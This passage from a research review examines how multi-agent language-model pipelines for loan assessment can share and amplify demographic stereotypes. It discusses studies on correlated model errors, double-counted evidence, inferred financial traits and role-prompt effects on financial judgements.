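Adding agents makes the system more consistent, but when they all share the stereotype, it is also more consistently wrong about the applicant. If only one of four agents made the guess, the average penalty would be 1.5 points instead of 6, and they would refuse her 38 percent of the time instead of 73. A shared persona gives all four the same guess, so averaging their scores doesn't reduce the penalty.

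The gap between the two columns widens for only some applicants. With one agent deciding, someone 20 points above the cut-off would be refused 8 percent of the time with the stereotype and 2 percent without it. With four agents, that person would be refused less than 0.3 percent of the time either way. If applicants' scores were spread evenly over a wide range, the total number of refusals due to the stereotype would be the same with any number of agents, but averaging would concentrate them on the people whom the penalty pushes across the cut-off. The gap in approval rates between two groups could therefore stay the same while borderline applicants fared much worse.

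Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, give the general formula. If each of N agents has the same bias b and random errors with variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, the expected squared error of their average is

b² + σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

In the loan example, b is 6, σ is 10 and ρ is zero, so the expected squared error falls from 136 with one agent to 61 with four. Adding more agents would reduce it further, but never below 36. Correlation between the agents' random errors would raise that limit.

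Fortuna and Bertalanič also measured the effect with 13 fairly small open models and teams of up to 30 agents. On estimation problems, such as working out an order of magnitude from a few rough facts, copies of the same model mostly erred in the same direction. This shared bias made up about 87 percent of the squared error, and averaging the copies' answers reduced the typical error by only about 6 percent. The agents answered separately and had no shared description to read, so the bias came from the models themselves.

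The calculation is a simplification, because MASCA's final agents weigh the reports in words instead of averaging numbers. But no way of combining the reports can reliably remove a bias they all share. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves a related result for agents whose answers depend on the truth only through one shared representation. If that representation leaves the truth uncertain, adding agents cannot reduce the error rate below a certain minimum, and no statistic of their answers can distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one. Comparing the agents can show that one is harsher than another, but not that all of them are 6 points too harsh. To detect that, a lender would have to compare their scores with something else, such as repayment records.

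### One guess counted four times

The final agent can also mistake repetition for evidence. Suppose it starts with a 30 percent probability that the applicant will default. It then reads that her finances are "stretched", and treats this as 1.2 times as common among people who default as among people who repay (a likelihood ratio of 1.2). By Bayes' rule, the odds of default rise from 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, to 0.51, a probability of 34 percent.

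If four assessors repeat the sentence and the final agent counts each mention separately, it multiplies the odds by 1.2 four times, raising them to 0.89, a probability of 47 percent. A lender that refused applicants above 40 percent would approve her after the first calculation and refuse her after the second. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) states that repeated multiplication is correct only if the reports are independent given the truth. Four reports that repeat one persona are not independent in this way.

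Even 34 percent is too high if the sentence is only a guess from the record. Such a guess adds no information to the record, so the sentence is equally common among defaulters and non-defaulters with the same record. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability should stay at 30 percent.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* shows how fast such errors accumulate in a test with more than 20,000 calls to a language-model agent. As the number of reports based on the same source rose from 1 to 32, simple pooling became far too confident, and the share of its stated ranges that contained the true value fell from 94 percent to 26 percent. This overconfidence disappeared when the reports had independent sources.

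Whether language models make this mistake depends on the model and on what it knows about the reports. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave four models false claims about invented people, supported by either one news report or three identical ones from different outlets. Phi4, a fairly small model, accepted 21 percent of the claims with one report and 90 percent with three. Llama 3.2's acceptance rate rose from 6 to 71 percent. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model since superseded, rose from 64 to 76 percent, which wasn't a significant increase.

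A note that the copies came from a single wire story made no significant difference to the two smaller models, but with the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims. The note worked less well when the reports were worded differently. Gemini accepted every claim backed by three such reports without the note, and still accepted 36 percent when told they were rewrites of one story. This last condition is the closest to a credit pipeline, where each assessor would put the persona's sentence into its own words. "Stretched finances" might become "limited savings capacity" in one report and "high household commitments" in another.

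Newer models can do better at discounting reports that share errors. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave four models six reports from two sources and told them exactly how much reports from the same source shared errors. In one condition, three agreeing reports from the same source were worth 1.70 independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both gave them a weight of 1.70, while Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them 2.64. When the reports from each source were complete copies, and so worth only one report in total, Haiku gave three of them a weight of 2.9. GPT-6 Luna, by contrast, largely ignored the reports.

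Shao and colleagues also tried an instruction to count each source only once. It improved Haiku's answers when the reports were copies, but made them worse when the reports were independent. Opus and Sol also did worse on independent reports, because they followed the instruction and discarded good evidence. The same could happen in a credit pipeline, where the assessors' reports share the persona but also contain separate work on credit history, income and debt. The models with near-perfect weights had prompts that specified exactly how the reports depended on each other. A final agent that didn't know which sentences came from the persona would have to work out this dependence itself.

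### Experiments on bias in groups of models

The study closest to lending is *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* by Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025). They built 20 systems, each combining three different language models from a pool of ten by five providers. Twelve systems predicted whether a person earned over 50,000 dollars, using 488 records from the Adult Income census data, and eight predicted credit risk, using 763 records from the German Credit data. Every model saw the person's sex along with the other fields.

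The models debated each case for up to five rounds or until they all agreed. In one version, called Memory, each model read the others' answers and suggested changes. In the other, called Collective Refinement, all three wrote a draft before reading the other drafts. Madigan and colleagues then compared the difference in accuracy between men and women with the same difference for each model working alone. They highlighted three of the income systems:

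| Models | Accuracy gap of each alone | Gap after Memory | Gap after Collective Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.099 |

Debate made the first system's gap larger than any member's and the second system's gap smaller. In the third, the models ended up at or near the level of the least biased member. Across all the systems, the accuracy gap fell by a median of 3 percent on the income data and 8 percent on the credit data, compared with a model working alone. A few systems did much worse. At the 95th percentile, the gap grew by 38 percent on the income data and 45 percent on the credit data, and at the 99th it more than doubled on both.

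Madigan and colleagues conclude that lenders can't predict a system's bias from the bias of its parts. Their examples are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the tables give no margins of error. About a third of the people in the Adult Income data are women, so a sample of 488 would include around 160 women. Changing three decisions about them could raise the accuracy gap by almost 0.02, enough to account for the difference between Mistral Nemo's 0.115 and the first system's 0.133 after a Memory debate.

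Some of the largest increases also depend on the baseline. Madigan and colleagues report that debate multiplied some gaps by as much as ten. In the third system, the difference in precision between men and women was 0.256 after the Memory debate. That is eleven times the gap of one member, Grok 4 (0.023), but slightly less than the gap of another, Claude Sonnet 4 (0.277). It is less surprising for a system to end up close to one of its members than for debate to amplify bias tenfold. The credit results are also weakened because the German Credit data don't reliably record the borrowers' sex.

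The advice to test the complete system still holds, because a lender that tests only the parts won't find out whether discussion between the models increases or reduces bias. The experiment shows that discussion can do either, but it doesn't show that one model's written guess passes to the others.

*Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question more directly. One agent summarised patterns in a set of student records, and another read the summary and predicted which students would fail. Wu and colleagues secretly instructed one agent or both to favour female or male students in borderline cases. To measure the effect, they added the fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other group's.

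On a dataset of mathematics grades, when only the summary writer had the instruction to favour female students, this total was 23 percentage points for Gemini 3, 15 for Qwen3.6+, 7 for GPT-5.4, and close to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Biased text from an upstream agent can therefore change the predictions of an agent without that instruction, but it doesn't always. The bias in this experiment was deliberate, and the summary described a dataset rather than a person, so the numbers don't carry over to applicant personas.

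In *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied stereotypes that arose without such an instruction. Four agents answered questions where the right answer was "unknown" and the alternatives were stereotypes. They then read each other's answers and could revise their own. Stereotypes spread mostly in the first round of messages and rarely declined afterwards. Agents did better when they had fewer links to each other, and when the experimenters had assigned them no group identity.

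Results varied greatly by model. When agents had no group identities, GPT-4.1 mini avoided stereotypes on a standard set of bias questions in 93.1 percent of cases, both alone and in cooperative discussions. Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 66.0 percent alone to 59.6 percent in discussions. The measure somewhat exaggerates the effect of discussion, because a conversation counts as a failure if even one of the four agents ends with a stereotyped answer.

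### Errors that different models share

A lender that uses a different model for each assessor may still get shared errors, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

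Errors were more similar between models from the same company or with the same architecture. They were also more similar between more accurate models, even when the models came from different companies. Replacing a weak model with a strong one might therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch by asking another model.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate résumés for job openings and simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model, around 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants independently and at random, the figure would have been 0.3 percent. Part of the difference is legitimate, since good models should agree about who is unqualified. But applicants whom the models misjudged would have had little chance of a better result from another employer.

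*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) collected daily calls to buy or sell 24 large US stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek between February and November 2026. Although the models didn't see each other's answers, their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9 percent of the time, while three independent voters with the models' individual accuracy would have reached 64.9 percent.

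Zhang's correlation is so high largely because all three models nearly always recommended "buy" when they rated the same stock. If every model gives the same answer, they are either all right or all wrong. The study covers one market and mostly technology stocks, so it offers little evidence about loans. But it does show that models from three companies can strongly favor the same answer without communicating. If they do, a common persona would add another shared error to those they already have.

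### When later agents correct errors

Several agents can also do better than one. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, a team of five different models outperformed its members on estimation problems because their biases partly cancelled out. On questions with a definite right answer, mixed teams beat their average member but not their best one. When agents could read each other's answers and revise their own, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 34 to 62 percent in teams of five. Having one other agent in the team helped about as much as having 29. Fortuna and Bertalanič think much of the gain came from the chance to reason before answering again, since the original prompt asked for the answer first.

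Errors can also fade along a chain of agents. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B answer factual questions in turn. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers. In chains of three, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents removed some true statements too.

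*From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports the opposite for errors the researchers planted in the first agent's instructions. In chain workflows, the error passed from one agent to the next, and repeated exposure made an agent more likely to adopt it. If each mention had an independent 20 percent chance of making an agent adopt the error, four mentions would have a 59 percent chance. An applicant persona has features of both experiments. The mistake starts with an ordinary model, as in the work of Jamshidi and colleagues, but reaches later agents as part of their input.

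In the Collective Refinement debates that Madigan and colleagues ran, every model read the record and reached its own view before it saw another opinion, so it could notice a disagreement and argue against it. With a persona, the assessors read it before they have formed any view, and its sentences look like facts about the case rather than opinions. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the claimed source of a message changes how much weight models give it, even when nothing confirms that source. The paper also warns that agents sharing a "generated intermediate", which would include a persona, may provide much less independent information than their number suggests.

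Later agents could also find a stereotype harder to correct than an ordinary factual error. An agent can check a false statement about photosynthesis against what it learned in training, but it didn't learn there whether a particular applicant is cautious, so it would have to notice that the record doesn't support the claim. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that models adopt errors more often when the errors match answers they already considered likely. A stereotype that one model learned in training is likely to match the expectations of another model trained on similar data.

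## What models infer about people's money habits and risk tolerance

To test what language models infer about people's finances, some researchers had a model invent people. Others had it score a finished profile or give investment advice, then changed the person's sex, country or caste and compared the answers. Nearly all of this work concerns investing rather than borrowing. Group labels seem to matter most when the model has little other information about the person, as when it must describe an applicant's character from a loan form.

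### Invented people and invented finances

Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, gave models no record at all. They had 12 models from OpenAI and Mistral "brainstorm" diverse user profiles, each with a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and main interest. After collecting 10,000 profiles from each model, they measured how closely the identity fields went with the others, using Cramér's V:

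V = √(χ² / (n × min(k − 1, r − 1)))

Here n is the number of profiles, k and r are the numbers of categories in the two fields, and χ² measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the fields were unrelated. V runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (the strongest possible association). Cao and colleagues rescaled V so that values above 1 exceed the usual threshold for a large effect.

On this scale, GPT-5 scored 1.07 for gender and occupation, 1.37 for ethnicity and occupation, and 0.40 for gender and social class. Newer models did not always do better. The average over all 16 pairs of fields was 0.80 for GPT-3.5, 0.68 for GPT-4o and 0.95 for GPT-5. But the measure counts every association as bias, including real ones. Most nurses are women, so a model that matched the workforce would score above zero.

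The researchers also tried an expert role, telling the model to act as a user-experience researcher. They found no significant reduction in bias for any of the 16 pairs, with oddly high p-values of 0.597 to 0.997. The paper describes a test for a reduction, and if that test was one-sided, a p-value above 0.5 means the average moved towards more bias. In that case, all 16 averages moved that way, and five of the increases would be significant in a test for the opposite effect, before correction for multiple tests. The result gives lenders no reason to expect that a professional job title will keep stereotypes out of a persona, and it doesn't rule out that such a title makes the stereotypes worse.

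The invented profiles contained no financial traits. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) came closer to a credit persona by having GPT-4o make up people's finances. Each prompt described someone in India by characteristics such as gender, age, education and employment, but gave no amounts of money. The model wrote advice and estimated the person's wealth, monthly income and savings before and after following it.

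In the first 1,404 responses, the invented starting resources averaged 264,700 rupees for men and 165,400 for women, a gap of 60 percent. The medians were much closer, at 27,000 and 25,000 rupees, a gap of 8 percent. The gap in averages was larger because a minority of profiles, many of them of older people, had very large sums. Average wealth was about 4,700 rupees at age 18 and 699,000 at age 70. After the advice, the gap in medians grew to 20 percent.

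Each prompt in a second set named one of 777 districts, and the average gap in starting resources fell to 2.5 percent. Mahajan concludes that the model relies less on gender when the prompt includes a person's district. Age could also explain the change, because the district profiles were all of young people, whose invented wealth was already small.

A third set added caste. The model estimated lower resources after the advice for the three official categories of disadvantaged groups than for the General category: 72,600 rupees lower for Other Backward Classes, 114,000 lower for Scheduled Castes and 113,100 lower for Scheduled Tribes. When the prompt left caste out, the estimates stayed close to those for the better-off General category rather than falling midway between the groups.

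Mahajan used a second model to judge the wording of the advice. It found more suggestions of saving, community support and home-based work for women, and more suggestions of investing and entrepreneurship for men. A human check of 200 judgements confirmed 97 percent, though a simple keyword count found little difference between the topics in advice for women and men.

### Risk scores for a complete profile

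The gaps were much smaller when models had a full financial profile and a scoring scheme. Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI for Finance*, built a test called FinRiskEval from 43 investor profiles, each with 16 features. They repeated every profile for ten countries, two sexes and two names per sex, which makes 1,720. The correct score is a sum of five parts:

RT = PFS + ISO + LAA + MCR + DOI

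The risk tolerance (RT) score is the sum of parts covering personal and financial stability, investment strategy and objectives, liquidity and asset allocation, market and currency risks, and dependency on investments. Totals range from −14 to 28. Country and gender earn no points, so any difference in score between copies of a profile that vary only in country or gender is an error.

Chawla and colleagues found modest differences between countries. The gap between a model's highest and lowest country averages ranged from 0.44 points for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 1.02 points for GPT-4o, or 2.4 percent of the scale. Yet their abstract makes the strong claim that no model was consistent across groups, "thereby violating AI and finance regulations". It also singles out GPT-4o for giving higher scores to Nigerian and Indonesian profiles. Indonesia ranked first, but Nigeria ranked fifth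 of ten, behind Sweden, the United States and Singapore. In the body of the paper, they call the country biases "mild" and see "no systematic disadvantage to any particular country", which fits their data better.

Differences between the sexes were also small and inconsistent. Averaged over the ten countries, GPT-4o's scores for men and women differed by less than 0.2 points in each of the three risk bands. Llama 3.1 405B gave men about half a point more in the middle band, and did so in eight of the ten countries. Some individual gaps exceeded one point, but the published averages imply that each comparison used only 20 profiles per sex, and the paper reports no significance tests.

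All eight models made a much larger error with cautious investors. For profiles in the lowest band, their average scores were 7 to 13 points above the target of −5. The test itself may account for part of this error. The target is a single number near the middle of the band, and the prompt listed the points available for each feature but few of the cut-offs. The prompt also reversed the published scheme for monthly investing. The scheme gives 2 points for investing under 10 percent of income and deducts 2 for over 30 percent, while the prompt gave a point for investing over 20 percent and deducted one for less.

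The answer key also makes assumptions of its own about people. These are the items under personal and financial stability:

| Feature | Highest points | Lowest points |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Under 30: +2 | Over 50: 0 |
| Dependants | None: +2 | Any: −1 |
| Annual income | Over $100,000: +2 | Under $50,000: −1 |
| Debt as a share of assets | Under 20%: +2 | Over 40%: −2 |
| Expenses as a share of income | Under 30%: +2 | Over 50%: −2 |

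The benchmark's answer key gives a childless 28-year-old 5 more points for risk tolerance than a 55-year-old parent with identical finances, which is about five times the largest gap between countries. It therefore marks a model correct for assuming that older people and parents tolerate less risk. The key also mixes risk tolerance with risk capacity, because it counts income, debt and expenses, which measure only capacity. A lender that used such a benchmark to check its persona writer would reward assumptions about age and family.

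The University of Zurich's *LLM's in Risk Profiling* (2025), by Thorsten Hens and Trine Nordlie, compared how ChatGPT-4, Google's Bard and bankers at a Swiss bank rated the risk profiles of ten clients from 1 to 5. In about half the cases, the chatbots' ratings did not differ significantly from the bankers'. The bankers' ratings varied more. The chatbots applied general rules and missed details of individual clients, so a model can agree with professionals on average and still describe a particular client poorly.

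### One word changed in a request for advice

Investment advice leaves a model more freedom than a scoring scheme does. In *The Worth of a "Wo"*, Foltyn and Olsson (2026) gave pairs of prompts to 33 models from five companies. The prompts in each pair differed only in the word "man" or "woman". The models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less into stock funds than men. The gap persisted across companies and model generations. It shrank but did not vanish when the prompt included more information about the investor.

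Real men and women also write different prompts. To separate the two effects, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had 1,000 American adults write requests for advice on spending and investing for *AI Financial Advice*. The researchers simulated people's financial lives from age 22. Each year, they gave each simulated person a request written by someone of similar age, income and employment status, and adjusted the amounts to fit. GPT-5.2 answered the request, and a smaller model turned the advice into amounts to spend, save and invest.

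For the gender test, they kept the 83 percent of requests that did not reveal the writer's sex and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. They then estimated

Y = β_D × FemaleAuthor + β_S × FemaleLabel + δ + ε

where Y is the change in the share of savings held in diversified stock funds, δ adjusts for age, income and employment, and ε is the remaining variation. β_D captures the effect of what women write, and β_S captures the effect of the label on identical text. They ran the same test with race labels. The results, in percentage points with standard errors in brackets, were:

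| Comparison | Effect of the text | Effect of the label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | −0.96 (0.15) | −0.54 (0.15) | −1.50 (0.21) |
| Black, compared with white | +0.66 (0.21) | +0.03 (0.18) | +0.69 (0.28) |
| Asian, compared with white | −0.65 (0.26) | −0.16 (0.18) | −0.81 (0.31) |

The label accounts for about a third of the gender gap. The other two thirds may not be bias, because men mentioned stocks more often while women wrote more about debt and safe places for savings, and an adviser should respond to what a client asks for. The label's effect is harder to justify because nothing else in the request changed. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the model may treat gender as a signal of risk preferences or job risk, or reproduce a stereotype. They call gender "a coarse signal" and argue that a model should ideally tell users when it makes this inference.

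The race labels had no detectable effect, but the standard errors are large enough that the Black label could have an effect of about a third of a point in either direction, and the Asian label slightly more. Choukhmane and colleagues also warn that companies may have trained their models to ignore explicit statements such as "I am Black". Names or dialect could still change the advice.

Such effects are easy to miss because the advice varies so much between calls. When the researchers sent the same request five times, the recommended stock share typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, twelve times the label effect. At the usual 5 percent significance level, an 80 percent chance of detecting a 0.54-point difference would take roughly

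2 × (2.8 × 6.5 / 0.54)² ≈ 2,300

calls with each label. A lender that compared a few dozen personas by eye would have almost no chance of noticing a difference of this size.

Leaving gender out of a prompt doesn't remove every clue to it. *Implicit bias in LLMs* (Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav, 2024) used 2,400 prompts to GPT-4 to test whether stereotypically male and female professions affect financial advice. The researchers report on a page titled *Is Chat-GPT's Financial Advice (Unintentionally) Gender Biased?* that people in the more "feminine" professions received less risky advice in simpler and more patronizing language, although no prompt stated a gender. Professions also differ in pay and job security, which could justify some difference in risk but hardly the patronizing tone. Loan forms usually include an occupation, so a persona writer could pick up the same cue.

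Human advisers are not a neutral standard either. *Gender differences in financial advice* (Bucher-Koenen, Hackethal and colleagues, 2025) used records of about 27,000 advisory meetings and found that advisers recommended more expensive funds to women than to men, even after accounting for risk, and gave women fee rebates less often. The paper links this pattern to stereotypes about clients, though the evidence is stronger for male advisers.

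### How much a stated risk tolerance counts

A guess about risk tolerance does more damage if the model using it gives it a lot of weight. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) measured this weight in investment advice. Ross and Lo generated 1,000 client profiles in which age, income, savings, debt and other characteristics varied almost independently of each other. Four OpenAI models then built a portfolio for each client from 20 products. Ross and Lo fitted a simple statistical model to predict the portfolios from the profiles and calculated how much each characteristic contributed to the prediction.

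The client's stated risk tolerance carried 88 percent of the predictive weight for the share in stocks with GPT-4o, 69 percent with GPT-5.4 Nano, 55 percent with GPT-5.4 and 54 percent with GPT-5.4 Mini. Ross and Lo call this reliance on one or two inputs "heuristic collapse". They measure it by summing the squares of each characteristic's share of the weight, so a score of 1 means that one characteristic carries all the weight. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for stocks. Making the models search the web first lowered the weight of risk tolerance to 81 percent for GPT-4o and 51 percent for GPT-5.4, but raised it to 63 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini.

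Some of this reliance is appropriate, because an investor's willingness to take risk should affect the portfolio. Ross and Lo object that the models largely neglected capacity for risk, which depends on factors such as income and the time until the client needs the money. They add that self-reported risk tolerance is unreliable and tends to rise in good markets and fall after losses.

MASCA's Contextualizer has to infer the applicant's risk tolerance, whereas the clients in these profiles provided their own. If an assessing agent gave the phrase "low risk tolerance" similar weight, a guess based on the applicant's sex or age could outweigh figures the applicant provided. Ross and Lo did not test loan decisions, and their profiles included neither gender nor race, so the size of this effect in lending is unknown.

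### The case for including demographic details

Leaving out demographic details can also distort a model's answers. For *AI and Perception Biases in Investments* (2025), Fedyk, Kakhbod and colleagues asked 1,272 Americans and GPT-4 to rate stocks, bonds and cash from 1 to 5. In 150 runs without demographic details, 83 percent of the model's answers most resembled those of people under 39 with above-median incomes, who made up about a quarter of the human sample used in the analysis.

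Fedyk and colleagues then tested whether the model favored growth investments themselves or was imitating a type of person who favors them. They added examples to the prompt in which young high earners disliked stocks and older low earners liked them. With 20 such examples, more than half of the answers resembled those of older people with low incomes. The default answers therefore seem to come from an assumed identity, and examples in the prompt can change the preferences that go with it.

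In another 1,200 runs, the prompt specified a sex, an age band and an income band. The model's average ratings of three assets for each of the eight resulting groups correlated at 0.73 with the human averages. Fedyk and colleagues conclude that the bias disappears when the prompt includes demographic details.

The 0.73 correlation is weaker support than it appears. Nearly every group of people rated stocks above bonds and bonds above cash, so a model can score well just by getting that order right. Using the default model's average ratings (4.6 for stocks, 4.0 for bonds and 2.9 for cash) for all eight groups would give a correlation of 0.86 with the human averages, without any demographic information. The correlations within each asset are more informative, at 0.78 for stocks, 0.77 for cash and 0.58 for bonds. The model also got the direction right for five of the six demographic differences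 that were significant in both the human and model answers. The exception was bonds, which women rated lower than men but the model rated higher when answering as a woman.

GPT-4 had thus learned some real differences between groups, and Mahajan's data suggest that GPT-4o had too. The finances it invented for different Indian states correlated at about 0.8 or more with the states' actual output per person. But this knowledge has limits. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and o1-mini were generally more risk-averse than the survey respondents they simulated. Their answers also depended on whether the prompt was in English or Chinese.

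These results can support a serious argument for demographic inference. If a system must estimate someone's risk tolerance without direct evidence, the average for that person's group has a smaller expected squared error than the overall average. Ignoring the group average doesn't make the system neutral either, because the model may default to the preferences of a young high earner. For an older woman on a low income, that default could be less accurate than the stereotype.

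In the human ratings that Fedyk and colleagues collected, demographics also do little to improve an estimate for one person. Men gave stocks an average of 3.93 and women 3.64, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations, as in the earlier illustration of overlapping groups. The published averages and standard errors imply that sex, age band and income band together explain only about 5 percent of the variation in stock ratings. These data support the statement that women rate stocks somewhat lower on average, but not the conclusion that a particular woman who answered no questions is averse to risk.

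The argument also depends on the system having to guess. A lender can ask applicants about their risk tolerance if it needs to know, or leave it out of the persona if it doesn't. GPT-4 adopted a default identity because the survey required a rating. A persona writer that could answer "not stated" would not have to assume either the group average or a young high earner.

Group information has better uses than guessing an individual's money habits or risk tolerance. Researchers can use it to estimate how a population would respond to a new product, because errors about individuals partly cancel out. Auditors need it to compare approval rates between groups or run matched-pair tests. An investment adviser may reasonably ask a client's age because it affects how long the money can stay invested. A lender can count dependants as a household cost without inferring the parent's character from them.

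### From investment advice to a loan persona

These experiments make it plausible that a persona writer would infer money habits from sex, age or caste, but they don't show who would benefit. An adviser that assumes a woman is cautious recommends fewer stocks to her. A lender that makes the same assumption might approve her more readily as a safer borrower, or might mark her down for lacking ambition if she wants the loan to start a business. The same persona description could also include assumptions about family costs that have the opposite effect. A gap of 0.54 points in recommended stock holdings therefore can't be used to predict the size of a gap in loan approvals, or even which group it would favor.

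The experiment by Choukhmane and colleagues partly resembles a credit pipeline because one model acted on another's text. The first model saw the gender label and wrote advice in prose. The second extracted amounts from that advice, and the amounts still differed by label. A small difference in one model's text can evidently carry over into a decision made by another. However, the second model had strict instructions to follow the advice, while a credit agent can weigh a persona against the rest of the record.

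A loan form also gives a model more facts than most of these prompts did. A model that reads an applicant's income and savings does not need to invent them, which removes the kind of gap that Mahajan measured. The form usually leaves spending habits and risk tolerance blank. None of these studies gave a model a real loan record and an instruction like the Contextualizer's, so there is still no measure of how often a model would guess these traits or how often its guess would change with the applicant's sex.

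## How the role given to the model changes its financial judgement

Telling a model "You are a senior credit-risk analyst" adds no information about the applicant, so any change it causes in an assessment comes from the model. Several research groups have measured such changes by varying the model's role while keeping the task or the evidence fixed. Most of the roles are types of investor or members of demographic groups, and none of the experiments involves a loan application.

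### One company report, ten readers

*The Analyst in the Prompt* (Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-controlled experiment, in which twelve open models read 3,575 annual and quarterly reports from large US companies. Each model read each report as a neutral analyst and in nine other roles, including a short seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls), a risk manager and a credit analyst. Each time, it gave two scores from −1 (bad outlook) to +1 (good outlook). The first was a personal recommendation, which the role could legitimately influence. The second covered only the evidence, and the prompt required it to be independent of any role.

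A role could still affect the evidence score in two ways. The models did not receive whole reports, only the eight passages that best matched a search query. A query that mentioned a short seller could return gloomier passages, and the role could also change how the model read whatever passages it received. To separate the two, Asaad and colleagues ran the test once with the role in the search query and once with a neutral query, so that every role received identical text. If β is the average difference between a role's score and the neutral analyst's score for the same report, the share of the effect that survives identical evidence is

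|β with identical passages| / |β with passages chosen for the role|

The main analysis covers four roles: short seller, risk manager, long-only investor (one who buys shares but never bets against them) and an investor with environmental and social goals. The average size of the published effects was 0.20 points with passages chosen for the role and 0.16 with identical passages. By that measure, about four fifths of the effect came from how the models read the text. On average, 69 percent of each effect remained with identical passages, which attributes the other 31 percent to the choice of evidence, but this average gives small effects as much weight as large ones.

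The average effect of the role varied widely between models, from 0.02 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.40 for Llama 3.1 8B, and larger models were not reliably less affected. Reports also differed in how much of the effect came from the choice of evidence and how much from judging the same evidence differently. In October 2023, Coca-Cola reported 15.4 billion dollars in cash and short-term investments, and a tax dispute that could cost more than 5 billion. Given identical passages, the model recommended buying as a long-only investor (+0.20) and selling as a short seller (−0.30). When each role had its own passages, the gap grew from 0.50 to 1.20, so the choice of evidence mattered more for this report.

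The appendix includes results for jobs that a lender might actually put in a prompt. These are the averages over all twelve models:

| Role | Effect with passages chosen for the role | Effect with identical passages |
|---|---|---|
| Short seller | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| Risk manager | −0.27 | −0.25 |
| Sell-side analyst | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Long-only investor | +0.11 | +0.05 |
| Credit analyst | +0.14 | +0.05 |

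The "risk manager" and "credit analyst" roles produced scores that differed by 0.30 points for identical text, though a lender might consider the two roles interchangeable. The job titles may not fully explain the difference, because each role came with its own instructions. The prompt told the risk manager to look for hazards and "focus on tail risks", and the credit analyst to consider debt, liquidity and the chance of deterioration. About two thirds of the credit analyst's effect came from the choice of passages. A short loan form needs no search for passages, so the last column is the better guide to a credit pipeline.

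Asaad and colleagues also tried moving the short seller's outlook from the model's role to a description of the user. The prompt made the model a neutral analyst and described a client who worried about large losses. This reduced the effect on the evidence score by 51 to 87 percent, depending on the model, with a median of 73 percent. The models apparently treated a role as an instruction on how to read, and a description of someone else more as background. This is only partly reassuring for credit assessment, because an applicant persona also describes someone else, but the assessing agents are meant to use it.

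### Demographic identities and unrelated tasks

*From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (Cao, Sun and Yue, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 235B in 23 mostly demographic roles, based on gender, race or origin, religion and profession. The models did five tasks to which these roles were irrelevant: household chores in a simulated home, online shopping, a card game, operating-system commands and database queries.

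The paper's headline figure, a loss of "up to 26.2%", is in percentage points. DeepSeek V3 scored 71.2 percent in the card game without a role and 45.0 percent as someone "from Africa". The next largest losses were also in the card game: 23.8 points for Qwen3 as "White", 23.4 for DeepSeek as "Asian" and 22.7 for DeepSeek as a Christian.

Typical changes were much smaller. In the paper's table for race and origin, 31 of the 72 results for the other four tasks were worse than the score without a role, 31 were better and 10 were the same. The median change was one point, and none exceeded 6.3 points. In the card game, 17 of the 18 results were worse, and the median change was a loss of about 12 points.

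The card-game losses don't follow a consistent stereotype. "White" was the best of the six racial and geographic roles for DeepSeek and the worst for Qwen3. The comparison prompt left out the whole exchange that assigned the role, including a scripted reply in which the model agreed to help, so some of the loss may come from the extra text or from playing any role. A neutral role, such as "a person", would have helped separate these effects from the effect of the identity.

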